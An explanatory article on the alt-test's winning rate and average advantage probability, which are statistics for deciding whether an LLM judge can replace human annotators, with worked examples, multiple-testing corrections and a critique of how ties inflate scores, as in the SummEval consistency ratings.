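# The winning rate as a summary of how LLM judges compare with human annotators, and its limits

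## How the winning rate is computed

The winning rate, written ω, is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how a large language model (LLM) compares with a group of people who label the same data. It is the share of those people whom the model statistically matches or beats, given an allowance for the fact that the model is cheaper. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, introduced it as part of a procedure they call the alternative annotator test, or alt-test. Researchers run the test when they want to hand a labelling job to a model and need grounds for doing so. (This winning rate is not the "win rate" of one chatbot against another, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the one chatbot's answer.)

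Annotators are the people who do the labelling. An LLM judge is a language model that does an annotator's work, such as marking an essay, picking the better of two chatbot answers, or deciding whether a restaurant review is positive about the food. Calderon and colleagues use "judge" for all of these tasks, whether or not another model wrote the text.

### Why a group of annotators stands in for the right answer

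Many of the labels LLM judges assign can't be checked the way anyone can check whether a program runs or a sum is correct. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that when the task is to rate the quality of a response, human judgment defines the correct label.

A gold label is the label a project treats as correct for an item. Producing one properly requires something like expert consensus or heavy quality control, and experts are expensive and often unavailable. Calderon and colleagues therefore assume no gold labels exist and approximate them with the collective responses of several annotators.

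*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, covers 631 student answers written in German. Between two and five trained raters marked each answer, and nobody merged their marks into a single official one. On some criteria the raters barely agreed. When they judged whether answers to one economics task reached a clear conclusion, their agreement was 0.035 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Researchers can use such data to test whether an LLM disagrees with the raters more than the raters disagree with each other, but not whether the LLM's marks are right.

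A simpler measure is how often the LLM gives the majority label for an item, but it is hard to interpret. Individual humans also depart from the majority, at a rate that varies with the task, so we don't know how high a score to expect. In Calderon and colleagues' results, which used 2024 models, GPT-4o matched the majority label on only 38% of items in a task with sixteen possible labels for how two words are related, yet it passed the alt-test. Mistral-v3 matched the majority on 78% of items about sentiment in restaurant reviews, but it failed, winning against only one annotator in ten. Both tests used the same margin. GPT-4o's score was respectable because pairs of human annotators agreed only 33% of the time on the word task, while Mistral-v3's was poor because pairs agreed 86% of the time on the reviews.

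Comparing the LLM with people solves the ceiling problem, but it makes agreement with the group of annotators the benchmark, and the annotators can all make the same mistakes. An LLM that shares those mistakes will look good on this measure, while one that avoids them will look worse than it is.

### From labels to better, tied and worse

The winning rate is computed from a random sample of items labelled by several annotators and by the LLM. On *The Alt-Test*, their code page, Calderon, Reichart and Dror accept two annotators as a minimum but recommend at least three. With two, setting one aside leaves only one person to compare against, so the result reflects that person's habits more than any consensus.

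Omar and colleagues describe the alt-test as a method for data in which the same annotators label every item. The definitions are slightly looser, because they compare each annotator with the LLM only on the items that annotator labelled. MT-Bench, one of the original ten datasets, has three annotators but only about two labels per item.

Suppose the annotators are Ana, Ben and Cara. The procedure first holds out one of them, say Ana, leaving Ben and Cara as the reference group. Each item Ana labelled then gets two alignment scores, one for how closely the LLM's label matches Ben's and Cara's labels, and one for how closely Ana's does. Ana's label is not part of the reference, so she gets no credit for agreeing with herself.

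How to score alignment depends on the kind of label:

- For categories, the score is accuracy (ACC). In the plain wording of *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a study that applied the test to its own LLM judge, this is "the fraction of remaining annotators who gave the same answer".
- For numerical ratings, it is the negative root mean squared error (−RMSE): take the distance from each remaining annotator's rating, square it, average the squares, take the square root and put a minus sign in front, so that higher is better. If Ben rates a summary 4 and Cara rates it 5, an LLM rating of 4 scores −√((0 + 1)/2), or about −0.71. A rating of 3 from Ana scores −√((1 + 4)/2), or about −1.58.
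- For free text, it is the average similarity (SIM) between the text and each remaining annotator's text, on whatever similarity measure suits the task.

When annotations are free text, the researcher has to choose how to measure their similarity, and that choice can change whether a model passes. One of the original datasets asks people to describe what a tangram (a figure made of flat geometric pieces) looks like. Calderon and colleagues compared the descriptions using embeddings, which are numerical representations of text produced by another model, and tried four embedding models. For the same descriptions, Gemini-Flash passed with two of them, with winning rates of 0.66 and 0.62, and failed with the other two, with rates of 0.42 and 0.32.

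For each item, the procedure compares the two scores and records only whether the LLM did better than Ana, tied with her, or did worse. How much closer the LLM was to the group makes no difference.

Ties are common when the labels are categories, and the LLM and the annotator can tie without agreeing. If Ben calls the food in a review "positive" and Cara calls it "negative", an LLM that answers "positive" scores one half. Ana scores one half too if she answers "negative", so she and the LLM tie with opposite labels. They also tie, at zero, whenever both give labels that neither Ben nor Cara gave. In simulations with unreliable annotators, Calderon and colleagues found that adding categories made the test easier to pass for this reason. They advise using a smaller margin in such cases and reporting plain accuracy against the majority.

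Let n be the number of items Ana labelled, a the number on which the LLM did strictly better than she did, and b the number on which it did strictly worse. The other n − a − b items are ties.

The LLM's advantage probability over Ana is the share of items on which its alignment score equals or exceeds hers. Ties count in full, so this is everything except the losses:

LLM's advantage probability = (n − b)/n = 1 − b/n

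Ana has an advantage probability over the LLM too, with the same definition turned round. Ties count in full for her as well:

Ana's advantage probability = (n − a)/n = 1 − a/n

The two add up to more than 1 whenever there are ties, because every tie goes into both. Subtracting one from the other removes the ties:

LLM's advantage probability − Ana's = (a − b)/n

The LLM's advantage probability depends only on how often it loses. The statistical test uses the difference between that probability and the annotator's, which depends on wins minus losses. For example, an LLM that does better than Ana on 30 of 100 items and worse on 15 has an advantage probability of 0.85, and so does one that does better on 5 and worse on 15. But the first is ahead of her by 15 items, and the second is behind by 10.

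### The test against one annotator

A difference of a few items in a sample of a hundred could be luck, so the alt-test runs a paired t-test for each annotator. This is a standard test of whether the average difference between matched measurements is larger than chance would plausibly produce. Each item contributes −1 if the LLM did better than the annotator, 0 if they tied and +1 if the LLM did worse. The average of these values is (b − a)/n, the LLM's net shortfall.

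The null hypothesis, which the LLM has to overturn, is that it is worse than the annotator by at least a margin ε:

LLM's advantage probability ≤ annotator's advantage probability − ε

The margin is the shortfall that a researcher will accept because the LLM costs less (Calderon and colleagues suggest values from 0.1 to 0.2, depending on who the annotators are). The test statistic is

t = ((b − a)/n − ε) / (s/√n)

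where s is the standard deviation of the −1, 0 and +1 values. In terms of the counts, s² = (a + b − (a − b)²/n)/(n − 1). A strongly negative t gives a small p-value, and a small enough p-value rejects the null hypothesis. The t-test needs at least 30 items per annotator for its assumptions to be reasonable. With fewer, Calderon and colleagues advise a test that does not assume a normal distribution, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

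Omar and colleagues, who include all three inventors of the alt-test, classify it as a one-sided non-inferiority test. Clinical trials use such tests when, for example, the makers of a cheaper drug want to show that it works about as well as the existing one. They don't need to meet the harder standard of showing that it works better.

An LLM "wins" against an annotator when the data rule out, at the chosen error rate, that it is worse by ε or more. Despite the name, an LLM can win even if it only matches the annotator or does slightly worse. The burden of proof is on the LLM, so the lack of a win is weak evidence. The LLM may be worse, or there may have been too few items to tell.

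### From separate tests to one number

With m annotators there are m tests and m p-values, and each extra test adds another chance of a false win. The tests also depend on one another, because each annotator's labels are part of the reference group in the other annotators' tests. Calderon and colleagues address both problems with the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejections that are false. They set this rate, q, at 5%.

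The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the p-value in position i with a threshold of its own:

threshold(i) = (i/m) × q / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

The sum in the denominator allows for dependence between the tests. With three annotators, the sum is 1.833 and the thresholds are 0.0091, 0.0182 and 0.0273. Without the sum, the thresholds would be 0.0167, 0.0333 and 0.05. The procedure finds the last position in the sorted list where the p-value is no larger than its threshold, then rejects the null hypothesis at that position and every earlier one.

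Calderon and colleagues advise applying a single correction to all of the p-values when a judge will work in several domains. With five domains and three annotators in each, the correction would cover 15 p-values, and a separate winning rate would then be computed for each domain.

The winning rate is then a simple count:

ω = (number of annotators for whom the test rejects the null hypothesis) / m

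If ω is at least 0.5, the LLM passes, and the researcher may use it in place of annotators. Calderon and colleagues chose this threshold themselves, and suggest that high-stakes fields may want a stricter one. They describe passing as winning against the majority, but exactly half is enough. GPT-4o passed the task about related words by winning against four of the eight annotators.

The essay-scoring study applied this rule with a margin of 0.15, using open models the researchers could run locally. (It calls ω the LLM's "win rate", so the confusion of terms also occurs in the literature.) On 90 of 103 scoring criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. That figure is a best case, because each task had around fifty or more combinations to choose from, and Calderon and colleagues' correction covers the annotators in one comparison, not a search over prompts. Of all the combinations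 the study evaluated, 42% passed.

### A worked example with three annotators

Let Ana, Ben and Cara each label the same 100 items, and let the margin be 0.15, the value that Calderon and colleagues suggest for skilled annotators such as trained students. Holding out each person in turn gives these invented but unremarkable results:

| Held out | LLM better (a) | Tied | LLM worse (b) | LLM's advantage probability | Annotator's advantage probability | Difference | p-value | Threshold | Win? |
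|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 55 | 15 | 0.85 | 0.70 | +0.15 | 0.00001 | 0.0091 | yes |
| Ben | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.0182 | yes |
| Cara | 15 | 60 | 25 | 0.75 | 0.85 | −0.10 | 0.21 | 0.0273 | no |

The comparison with Ana is easy to decide. The LLM is ahead of her by 15 items net, which is 30 points above the 15-point shortfall allowed under the null hypothesis. The standard error (the typical size of the sampling error in the difference) is about 6.6 points, so t is about −4.6, and chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap that large.

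The LLM and Ben each come out ahead on 20 items, and this tie counts as a win for the LLM. The null hypothesis is that the LLM is at least 15 percentage points behind Ben. If that were true, a sample of 100 items would give a result this even only about 1% of the time.

The LLM does not win against Cara, even though it trails her by only 10 points and the margin is 15. The standard error is about 6 points, so the data are still quite compatible with a true shortfall of 15. To win, the LLM has to be inside the margin by a distance that sampling error would rarely produce. With 40 untied items, as here, a net deficit of 4 would have given a p-value of about 0.04 before any correction, and a deficit of 6 about 0.08.

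Ties matter here too, even though they cancel out of the difference, because they make the values on individual items vary less, which shrinks the standard error. If the LLM and Ben had each won five items and tied on the other 90, the difference would still be zero, but the p-value would fall from 0.010 to less than 0.00001.

The LLM has wins over Ana and Ben, so ω = 2/3, and it passes.

The correction makes each win depend partly on the other annotators' results. Suppose Ben's p-value had been 0.02, above his threshold of 0.0182. With Cara's at 0.21, the LLM would keep only the win over Ana and fail with ω = 1/3. But if Cara's had been 0.025, just under her threshold of 0.0273, the procedure would have rejected all three null hypotheses, including Ben's, and ω would have been 1, even though the LLM's record against Ben was the same.

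Calderon and colleagues also allow researchers to weight the annotators by quality, both in the alignment scores and in the final count, so that a win over an experienced dermatologist counts for more than a win over an intern. If Cara had three times the weight of each of the others and the p-values did not change, the winning rate would be 2/5 and the LLM would fail. A related variant is for projects that have only one trusted expert. The expert's labels replace the reference group, and the test compares how well the LLM and the non-experts match them.

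The average advantage probability, ρ, is the mean of the LLM's advantage probabilities over all annotators. For the same table, it is (0.85 + 0.80 + 0.75)/3 = 0.80. Calderon and colleagues proposed ρ for comparing judges with each other because ω ignores the size of each win. They advise researchers to choose a judge by ρ and then report that judge's ω.

The winning rate ρ counts ties as wins for the LLM, so a ρ of 0.80 does not mean the LLM did better in four of five comparisons. Over the 300 comparisons in the example, the LLM did strictly better than the held-out annotator 65 times, tied 175 times, and did strictly worse 60 times. If ties count as wins for the annotators instead, the three annotators average 0.78 against the LLM.

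## The case for counting the annotators an LLM beats

A researcher who knows that a judge's ρ is 0.80 still has to decide whether to let the judge do the labelling, because neither ρ nor the older measures have an agreed pass mark. F1, for example, combines how many of the right labels a model finds with how many of its labels are right. Calderon and colleagues ask whether an F1 score of 0.6 is good enough and answer that nobody has established a criterion. A significance test can show that a score is above 0.6 by more than luck, but someone still has to justify using 0.6 as the threshold.

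The winning rate avoids the problem by using human annotators as the standard the LLM has to meet. When a task is hard, the annotators also agree with each other less often, which lowers that standard.

GPT-4o's results on two of the original datasets show what a researcher gains from this. In one, experts judged the emotional support that replies gave to queer teenagers. In the other, experts chose the better of two chatbot conversations. GPT-4o's ρ was 0.77 on both, and the margin was 0.2 on both, yet its winning rate was 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. A researcher who looked only at ρ would have had no reason to treat the two tasks differently. (Sample size may explain part of the gap: the annotators labelled an average of 640 items each in the first dataset and only 82 in the second.)

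Researchers who use ω still have to use their judgment to set the margin, the error rate and the share of annotators the LLM has to beat. But these numbers mean the same thing across tasks. A margin of 0.15 is always a net shortfall of 15 items in a hundred, whereas an F1 score of 0.6 might be excellent on one task and useless on another.

### One vote for each annotator

Calderon and colleagues use the example of an exam to argue for counting how many people an LLM beats. The LLM scores 70, and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The human mean is 60, so it would be accurate to report that the LLM beats the average human. But it beats only one of the three people, so its winning rate is 1/3. In this example, performance is measured against an answer key instead of the other annotators' labels, and the margin is zero because the comparison ignores cost.

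Published comparisons often give only the mean. Calderon and colleagues cite Schubert and colleagues (2023), who found that LLMs answered 85.0% of questions correctly on neurology board-style exams, against a human mean of 73.8%. Those two figures don't show how many of the people did better than the LLMs.

In the exam example, ρ would not have revealed the two losses either. If everyone's mistakes fall on questions independently, the LLM's advantage probabilities are 0.76, 0.76 and 0.94, so ρ, their mean, is 0.82.

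Pooled means are even less reliable when people do different amounts of work, as they often do on labelling projects. Suppose one of the same three people does 80% of the work and the others do 10% each. If the person who gets 20% right does the most work, the pooled human score is 32, and an LLM that scores 70 looks much better than the humans. If a person who gets 80% right does the most work, the pooled score is 74, and the LLM looks slightly worse than the humans. The winning rate is 1/3 in both cases, if each person has labelled enough items for a test.

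This is a good argument against pooled means, but it doesn't favour ω over ρ, which also averages one figure per annotator. ω still gives the busy annotator some extra influence, because a test on more items is more likely to detect a win, and because in the ordinary alt-test a busy annotator belongs to the reference group for more of the items.

Counting the annotators an LLM beats can also mislead. If the three scores were 60, 60 and 95, the human mean would be about 72. An LLM that scored 70 would fall just below the mean but still pass, because it beats two of the three people. That would be the wrong verdict if the person who scored 95 were the only one who knew the subject.

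### Weighting the votes

Calderon and colleagues' remedy is to give each annotator j a quality score Q_j. Researchers can take the scores from a qualification test or assign them by their own judgment. The winning rate becomes a share of the total weight:

weighted ω = (sum of Q_j over the annotators the LLM wins against) / (sum of Q_j over all annotators)

The weights can break ties in the alignment scores. When Ben and Cara disagree about a review and Cara has three times Ben's weight, a label that matches hers scores 3/4 and one that matches his scores 1/4, instead of one half each. If the LLM matches one of them and Ana matches the other, the LLM no longer ties with Ana on that review. It wins if it matches Cara and loses if it matches Ben. Weighting can therefore change the p-values as well as the final count.

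The result can depend heavily on the weights. In the example with scores of 60, 60 and 95, doubling the expert's weight gives ω = 2/4, which is still a pass, but any higher weight makes the LLM fail. Researchers should fix the weights before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick weights that produce the verdict they want. Calderon and colleagues also suggest using weights in subjective tasks such as spotting hate speech, to give more influence to annotators who are more sensitive to it or who belong to minority groups. A qualification test can't set these weights, because they depend on a view about whose opinion should count.

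### Choosing a judge and reporting on it

The size of wins is one reason to choose a judge by ρ and then report its ω. Two others are that the winning rate depends on the margin and that it can take only a few values when there are few annotators. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to publish every candidate's ρ, describe the annotators and their training, explain the choice of margin, and report how well the annotators agree with each other.

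Reporting ω as well can prevent a bad choice. On SummEval, a dataset of ratings for machine-written summaries, Mistral-v3 had the highest ρ of six models, at 0.62, but its ratings correlated with the human ones at only 0.12, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o. A researcher who followed the advice would have selected Mistral-v3, then kept the human annotators after finding that its winning rate was 0.

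However, none of the reporting recommendations includes testing the chosen judge on a fresh sample. A researcher who tries twenty prompts and keeps the one with the highest ρ will tend to keep one that was lucky on those particular items, and its winning rate will benefit from the same luck if it is computed on the same items. The obvious fix is to select the judge on some of the items and compute ω on the rest, though this leaves fewer items for the test.

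A winning rate is also easy to check when there are few annotators, because a paper can print every comparison behind it. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), a study of how models handle questions with false assumptions, tested its LLM judge against three graduate students in language processing. Its table has a row for each student showing both advantage rates, the corrected p-value and whether the LLM won, with separate results for 74 questions with true assumptions and 72 with false ones.

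### What false-discovery control guarantees

Calderon and colleagues are about half right when they write that their correction for multiple tests "ensures that the observed WR ω is reliable" and doesn't overstate the true share of wins.

The alt-test holds the false discovery rate to 5%. This rate is the share of rejections that are false, averaged over repeated samples. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) defines that share as zero for a sample with no rejections.

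That limits how far ω can overstate the true share, which is the fraction of annotators whom the LLM actually beats, matches or trails by less than the margin. False wins can't be a larger fraction of all the annotators than of the wins. So if they average at most 5% of the wins, they average at most 5% of the annotators, and the expected value of ω is at most five percentage points above the true share.

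Controlling false discoveries doesn't limit the number of real wins that the tests miss, so it doesn't make ω an unbiased estimate of the true share. A procedure that never declared a win would have a false discovery rate of zero and a winning rate of zero, however good the LLM was.

The number missed can be large. If an LLM is exactly level with each of three annotators, on 100 items with 60 ties per comparison and a margin of 0.15, the true share is 1. For any one annotator, the chance of a win is about 49% if the p-value must meet the strictest of the three thresholds (0.0091) and about 67% if it must meet only the loosest (0.0273). The actual chance lies between these, depending on the other p-values, so ω will average between about a half and two-thirds.

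The winning rate ω can be useless when each annotator rates very few items. *STATe-of-Thoughts* had 288 annotators who rated only ten pairs each. It called the individual tests "severely underpowered" and reported the advantage probability instead of ω.

The choice of correction adds to the problem. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure is valid however the tests depend on each other, but *Multiple testing* (2026) notes that it is less powerful than the standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which requires the tests to be independent or dependent only in certain ways. The survey *Type I error rate control for testing many hypotheses* (2010) calls corrections like Benjamini-Yekutieli substantially more conservative when the dependence is weak and positive, and reports simulations in which the standard procedure still controlled false discoveries well under realistic dependence. Nobody seems to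 have established how the alt-test's comparisons depend on each other, so the cautious choice is defensible, though it gives the LLM fewer wins.

Two of the alt-test's inventors had earlier worked on a closely related problem. In *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) asked on how many datasets one algorithm truly outperforms another. ω is meant to answer nearly the same question, with annotators in place of datasets. When they simulated 100 independent datasets on which two algorithms were equally good, counting the p-values below 0.05 gave at least one false win in 96% of runs.

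They recommended a different guarantee, which puts a 5% limit on the probability of overstating the count. When the tests may be dependent, the researcher multiplies the smallest of the N p-values by N, the next by N − 1, and so on, stopping at the first product above 0.05. The count is the number of products before that one. In the worked example with Ana, Ben and Cara, the products are 0.00003, 0.02 and 0.21, so the count is two. The researcher can then state, with 95% confidence, that the LLM is within the margin of at least two of the three annotators. The winning rate in that example was also two out of three, but false-discovery control doesn't support such a statement.

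For three annotators, this method, called the Holm procedure when it is used to identify the individual wins, is usually more lenient too. Its thresholds are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, all higher than the alt-test's. A p-value of 0.02 for Ben made the LLM fail the alt-test, but the LLM would still have had two wins under the Holm procedure. The alt-test's correction finds more wins only when the p-values fall within a narrow range. With dozens of annotators, the alt-test's correction can be the more lenient one, and Dror and colleagues suggest false-discovery control for large numbers of tests where a few errors are tolerable. But most alt-tests have few annotators, and for those the Holm procedure looks like the better choice.

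Neither correction solves the problem of weak tests. In one of Dror and colleagues' comparisons, the Mate parser (a program that works out the grammar of sentences) scored higher than Redshift on all seven datasets, but the difference was significant on only two. Combining the evidence across datasets showed that Mate was truly better on at least five. That calculation requires independent tests, so it can't be used for annotators who serve in each other's reference groups. The version that allows for dependence could establish that Mate was better on only one dataset.

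Medical researchers have long known about this danger. When reviewers count how many trials of a treatment reached significance, small trials that missed a real effect look like votes against the treatment. McKenzie and Brennan (2019), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook on systematic reviews, call this kind of vote counting "unacceptable". The parallel with ω is only partial, because reviewers usually want to know about one treatment effect, whereas a researcher may want to know how many annotators an LLM can match. But a missed win still lowers ω, just as a missed effect lowers the count of significant trials.

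Splitting the data by annotator may waste information. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a test that pools the annotators passed more of the LLMs that were better than the humans, while wrongly passing worse ones at the same rate. The advantage was largest when there were few items, and they suspect it comes from pooling.

### Why the pass mark is one half

The threshold of 0.5 has no special statistical justification. Calderon and colleagues chose it because an LLM that reaches it is more likely than not to hold an advantage over a human. That reasoning applies to the true share of annotators the LLM matches. Because ω tends to fall below the true share when tests are weak, an LLM can fall short of 0.5 even though it matches most of the annotators. The alt-test also never tests whether the true share is at least a half.

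A different mark would have changed many of the original verdicts. In the main results, 25 of the 56 pairings of a 2024 model with a dataset passed. Five of those had a winning rate of exactly 0.5, so they would have failed if the rule had required more than half. Only 13 would have passed with a mark of 0.75. A lab that wants rough labels for a first look at its data could reasonably accept a mark of 0.5, while a hospital that wants labels for skin lesions might require the LLM to match every dermatologist it was tested against.

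## The case for averaging the advantage probability

The winning rate ω often doesn't help a researcher choose between judges, because several receive the same value. On MT-Bench, where experts picked the better of two chatbot conversations, all six 2024 models that Calderon and colleagues tested had a winning rate of 0. On Framing, a set of yes-or-no questions about news articles on climate change, four of the six had a winning rate of 1. The average advantage probability ρ separates the models in both groups, ranging from 0.68 to 0.77 on MT-Bench and from 0.83 to 0.92 among the four on Framing. GPT-4o had the highest ρ on both datasets, and it also matched the majority label most often.

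Write ρ_j for the LLM's advantage probability over annotator j. With m annotators,

ρ = (ρ_1 + ρ_2 + … + ρ_m) / m

If we pick an annotator at random, and then a random item that they labelled, ρ is the chance that the LLM did as well as or better than the annotator on that item. Calderon and colleagues argue that this makes ρ easier to interpret than F1, a correlation or a kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance). That seems right, because few people could explain what a kappa of 0.6 means, but most can understand that a ρ of 0.8 means the LLM is at least as close to the other annotators as a random colleague is, four times out of five.

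ρ also moves in much smaller steps than ω. With three annotators and 100 items each, ρ can take 301 values and ω only four. And because ρ involves no hypothesis test, nobody has to choose a margin or an error rate, and a small sample makes ρ noisier without pulling it down. That is why *STATe-of-Thoughts* could fall back on advantage probabilities.

### One scale for every kind of label

Calderon and colleagues' other argument for ρ is that it works the same way for categories, ratings and free text. A researcher doesn't have to switch between accuracy, correlation and text similarity as the task changes.

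The tangram descriptions show why this is useful. The average similarity between Gemini-Flash's descriptions and the human ones ranged from 0.28 to 0.79 across the four embedding models. Most of this variation came from the models' different scales, since the similarity between people's descriptions also ranged from 0.28 to 0.78. Gemini-Flash's ρ ranged only from 0.53 to 0.61. ρ depends only on which of two scores is higher, so stretching or shifting the scale doesn't change it.

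However, the same ρ can mean different things on different tasks, because some tasks produce far more ties. Suppose the LLM ties with an annotator on a share t of the items, and on the rest it does better exactly as often as it does worse. The LLM is then level with the annotator, and its advantage probability is

(1 + t) / 2

An LLM judge that is level with a human annotator has an advantage probability of about 0.50 if ties almost never happen, as with free text, and 0.90 if 80% of items are ties.

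In published results, Gemini-Flash had a ρ of 0.61 on the tangrams and won against 66% of the annotators, while Mistral-v3 had a higher ρ of 0.81 on sentiment in restaurant reviews but won against only 10%. The margin was 0.1 in both cases, and the review annotators had each labelled more items, so a shortage of data doesn't explain Mistral-v3's low winning rate. Anyone who compares ρ across datasets needs to know how common ties were.

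### The judge that never does worse

Calderon and colleagues define an optimal judge as one with ρ = 1. Such a judge never does worse than the held-out annotator on any item. They prove that two simple rules achieve this:

- If accuracy is the alignment score, the judge gives the label that the most annotators chose.
- If the alignment score is −RMSE, the judge gives the mean of all the annotators' ratings.

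The proof for accuracy works by counting votes. Suppose we hold out an annotator, Ana. If she gave the majority label, she and the judge have the same label and therefore the same score, and this tie counts in the judge's favour. If she gave another label, at least as many annotators chose the majority label as chose hers. Holding her out removes one vote from her label, so the judge matches more of the remaining annotators than she does and wins.

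For example, suppose three of five annotators call a review positive, two call it negative, and the judge answers "positive". When the procedure holds out one of the two who said "negative", three positive votes and one negative vote remain, so the judge scores 3/4 and the annotator scores 1/4. The argument still works if two labels tie for first place and the judge picks one of them at random, because holding out an annotator who chose the other label removes her vote for it.

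The proof for ratings relies on a standard fact about the mean: the sum of squared distances from a set of numbers is smallest when we measure from their mean. Let h̄ be the mean of all the ratings and h_A be Ana's rating. If the two are equal, the judge and Ana tie. If they differ, then

Σ_{k≠A} (h̄ − h_k)² < Σ_k (h̄ − h_k)² < Σ_k (h_A − h_k)² = Σ_{k≠A} (h_A − h_k)²

The first sum is the judge's squared distance from the remaining annotators. Adding Ana back makes it larger, because her rating differs from the mean. Replacing the mean with Ana's rating makes the sum larger again. Removing Ana from the sum then changes nothing, because her distance from herself is zero. So the judge is closer to the remaining annotators than Ana is.

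Ana rates a summary 1, Ben and Cara both rate it 4, and the judge rates it 3. When Ben is held out, the judge's squared distances from Ana's and Cara's ratings add up to 4 + 1 = 5, and Ben's add up to 9 + 0 = 9. When Ana is held out, the sums are 2 for the judge and 18 for Ana.

Calderon and colleagues leave the winning rate, ω, out of the theorem because it depends on the number of items and the margin, so even an optimal judge can have a low ω. For example, suppose three annotators sort 30 items into two categories. They all agree on 24, and each is the odd one out on two of the other six. A judge that always gives the majority label beats each annotator on two items and ties on 28, so its average advantage probability, ρ, is 1. Its ω is 0 with a margin of zero, because each p-value is about 0.08, but rises to 1 with a margin of 0.15.

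The theorem shows that a majority vote is enough for a perfect ρ, but a judge can also get one without matching the majority. Suppose Ana and Ben call a review positive, while Cara and the LLM call it negative. With Ana held out, the LLM matches Cara and Ana matches Ben, so the LLM and Ana each score one half. The same happens with Ben held out. With Cara held out, neither she nor the LLM matches anyone, so both score zero. The LLM ties with all three annotators, and because ties earn full credit, its ρ is perfect even though it gave the minority label.

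A judge that did this on all six split items, and agreed with the annotators on the other 24, would also have a ρ of 1, although it would match the majority on only 80% of the items. More generally, a judge that picks a label one vote behind the leader never loses to any annotator on that item. Ratings have the same problem. In the example with ratings of 1, 4 and 4, the judge would get full credit for any answer from 1 to 4.

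With many annotators, few items will have a runner-up just one vote behind. But with three, the recommended minimum, every two-to-one split has this problem.

### How ρ ranks models

Calderon and colleagues checked whether ρ puts models in roughly the same order as traditional measures do. They used Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On the five datasets with categories, the average τ between ρ and accuracy was 0.92. On the other datasets, excluding SummEval, the traditional measure was a correlation or an average similarity, and the average τ was 0.84. These rankings are very similar, since six models form 15 pairs and reversing one pair lowers τ from 1 to 0.87.

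The model with the highest correlation also had the highest ρ on eight of the ten datasets. One exception was 10K Prompts, where people rated the quality of prompts. GPT-4o had the highest correlation there and GPT-4o-mini had the highest ρ, but their correlations were 0.47 and 0.46, so the two measures barely disagreed.

The disagreement was severe on SummEval, the other exception. ρ and the correlation ordered 11 of the 15 model pairs in opposite ways, which gives a τ of about −0.47.

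These results make it unlikely that ρ measures something unrelated to quality. They also suggest that a researcher who only wants to choose between models on one dataset will usually get the same answer from plain accuracy.

### Full credit for ties

The most serious objection to ρ is that the LLM gets as much credit for a tie as for a win. This matters whenever one judge ties more often than another.

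Take two judges, A and B, each compared with the same annotator on the same 100 items:

| Judge | Better | Tied | Worse | Advantage probability | Net advantage | p-value at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.0006 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.80 | +0.20 | below 0.00001 |

Judge A never does better than the annotator and does worse on ten items. Judge B does better twice as often as it does worse. A researcher who chose by advantage probability would still pick A. The winning rate doesn't distinguish the judges at this margin because both win, though only B would win at a margin of 0.1. B has a clearly higher net advantage, which is the share of items on which a judge does better than the annotator minus the share on which it does worse.

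A can be a reasonable choice if the annotator's work was already good enough and the researcher only cares how often the LLM would make it worse, since A does so half as often as B. But B is the better choice for someone who wants labels as close as possible to the consensus, and that goal is closer to Calderon and colleagues' purpose.

A simple repair would be to give half credit for a tie. The advantage probability would then be

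(a + (n − a − b)/2) / n = 1/2 + (a − b)/(2n)

where a and b are again the numbers of items on which the LLM did better and worse. A would score 0.45 and B would score 0.60. Being level with a human would always give 0.50, however common ties were, so the figure would be easier to compare across tasks. Siding with Cara against Ana and Ben would no longer earn as much as siding with the majority, which beats Cara and ties with the other two. The price is that even a perfect judge would usually score below 1, because it would still tie with every annotator who gave the majority label. That seems a price worth paying.

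A paper could also report the annotator's advantage probability next to the LLM's, as the study of questions with false assumptions did. Readers could then subtract one from the other to see which judge was ahead. The annotator's figure is 1.00 against A and 0.60 against B.

Researchers treat ties differently, which makes published figures harder to compare. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from law exams, had three legal experts rate 50 answers from 0 to 10 and compared them with a judge that combined several LLMs. For each item, it recorded −1 or +1 depending on whether the judge or the held-out expert was closer to the mean of the other two experts' ratings. The judge won against all three experts with the margin set to zero. But this coding has no value for a tie, so any tie that isn't dropped has to count as a win for one side. For a judge like A, the share of wins would be 0 if ties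 went to the expert and 0.90 if they went to the LLM. With ties going to the LLM, A would also appear far ahead of the expert in the test.

### When almost every label is the same

Ties also explain most of the problem on SummEval, where Mistral-v3 ranked first on ρ despite correlating very weakly with the human ratings. Three experts rated 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Consistency means that the facts in the summary match the article, and the experts gave a 5 in 89% of their consistency ratings.

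Calderon and colleagues' results for Consistency alone show what ρ was picking up:

| Model | Share of ratings that were 5 | ρ | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-v3 | 97% | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1 | 58% | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Gemini-Flash | 39% | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31% | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Gemini-Pro | 18% | 0.32 | 0.59 |

Ranking the models by ρ gives almost exactly the same order as ranking them by how often they gave a 5. Mistral-v3 gave a 5 to nearly everything, so it tied with the experts on most summaries, but it was very bad at telling which summaries had errors. On Coherence, where the human ratings were spread across the scale, its ρ was the lowest of the six models.

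The winning rate doesn't protect against this. Mistral-v3's ω was 0 across all four aspects together, but Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each aspect separately. On Consistency, Mistral-v3 won against all three experts, and none of the other models won against any. Mistral-v3 therefore passed the alt-test on Consistency, although it was the one model that could hardly tell a faithful summary from an unfaithful one. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that gave every summary a 5 would also pass.

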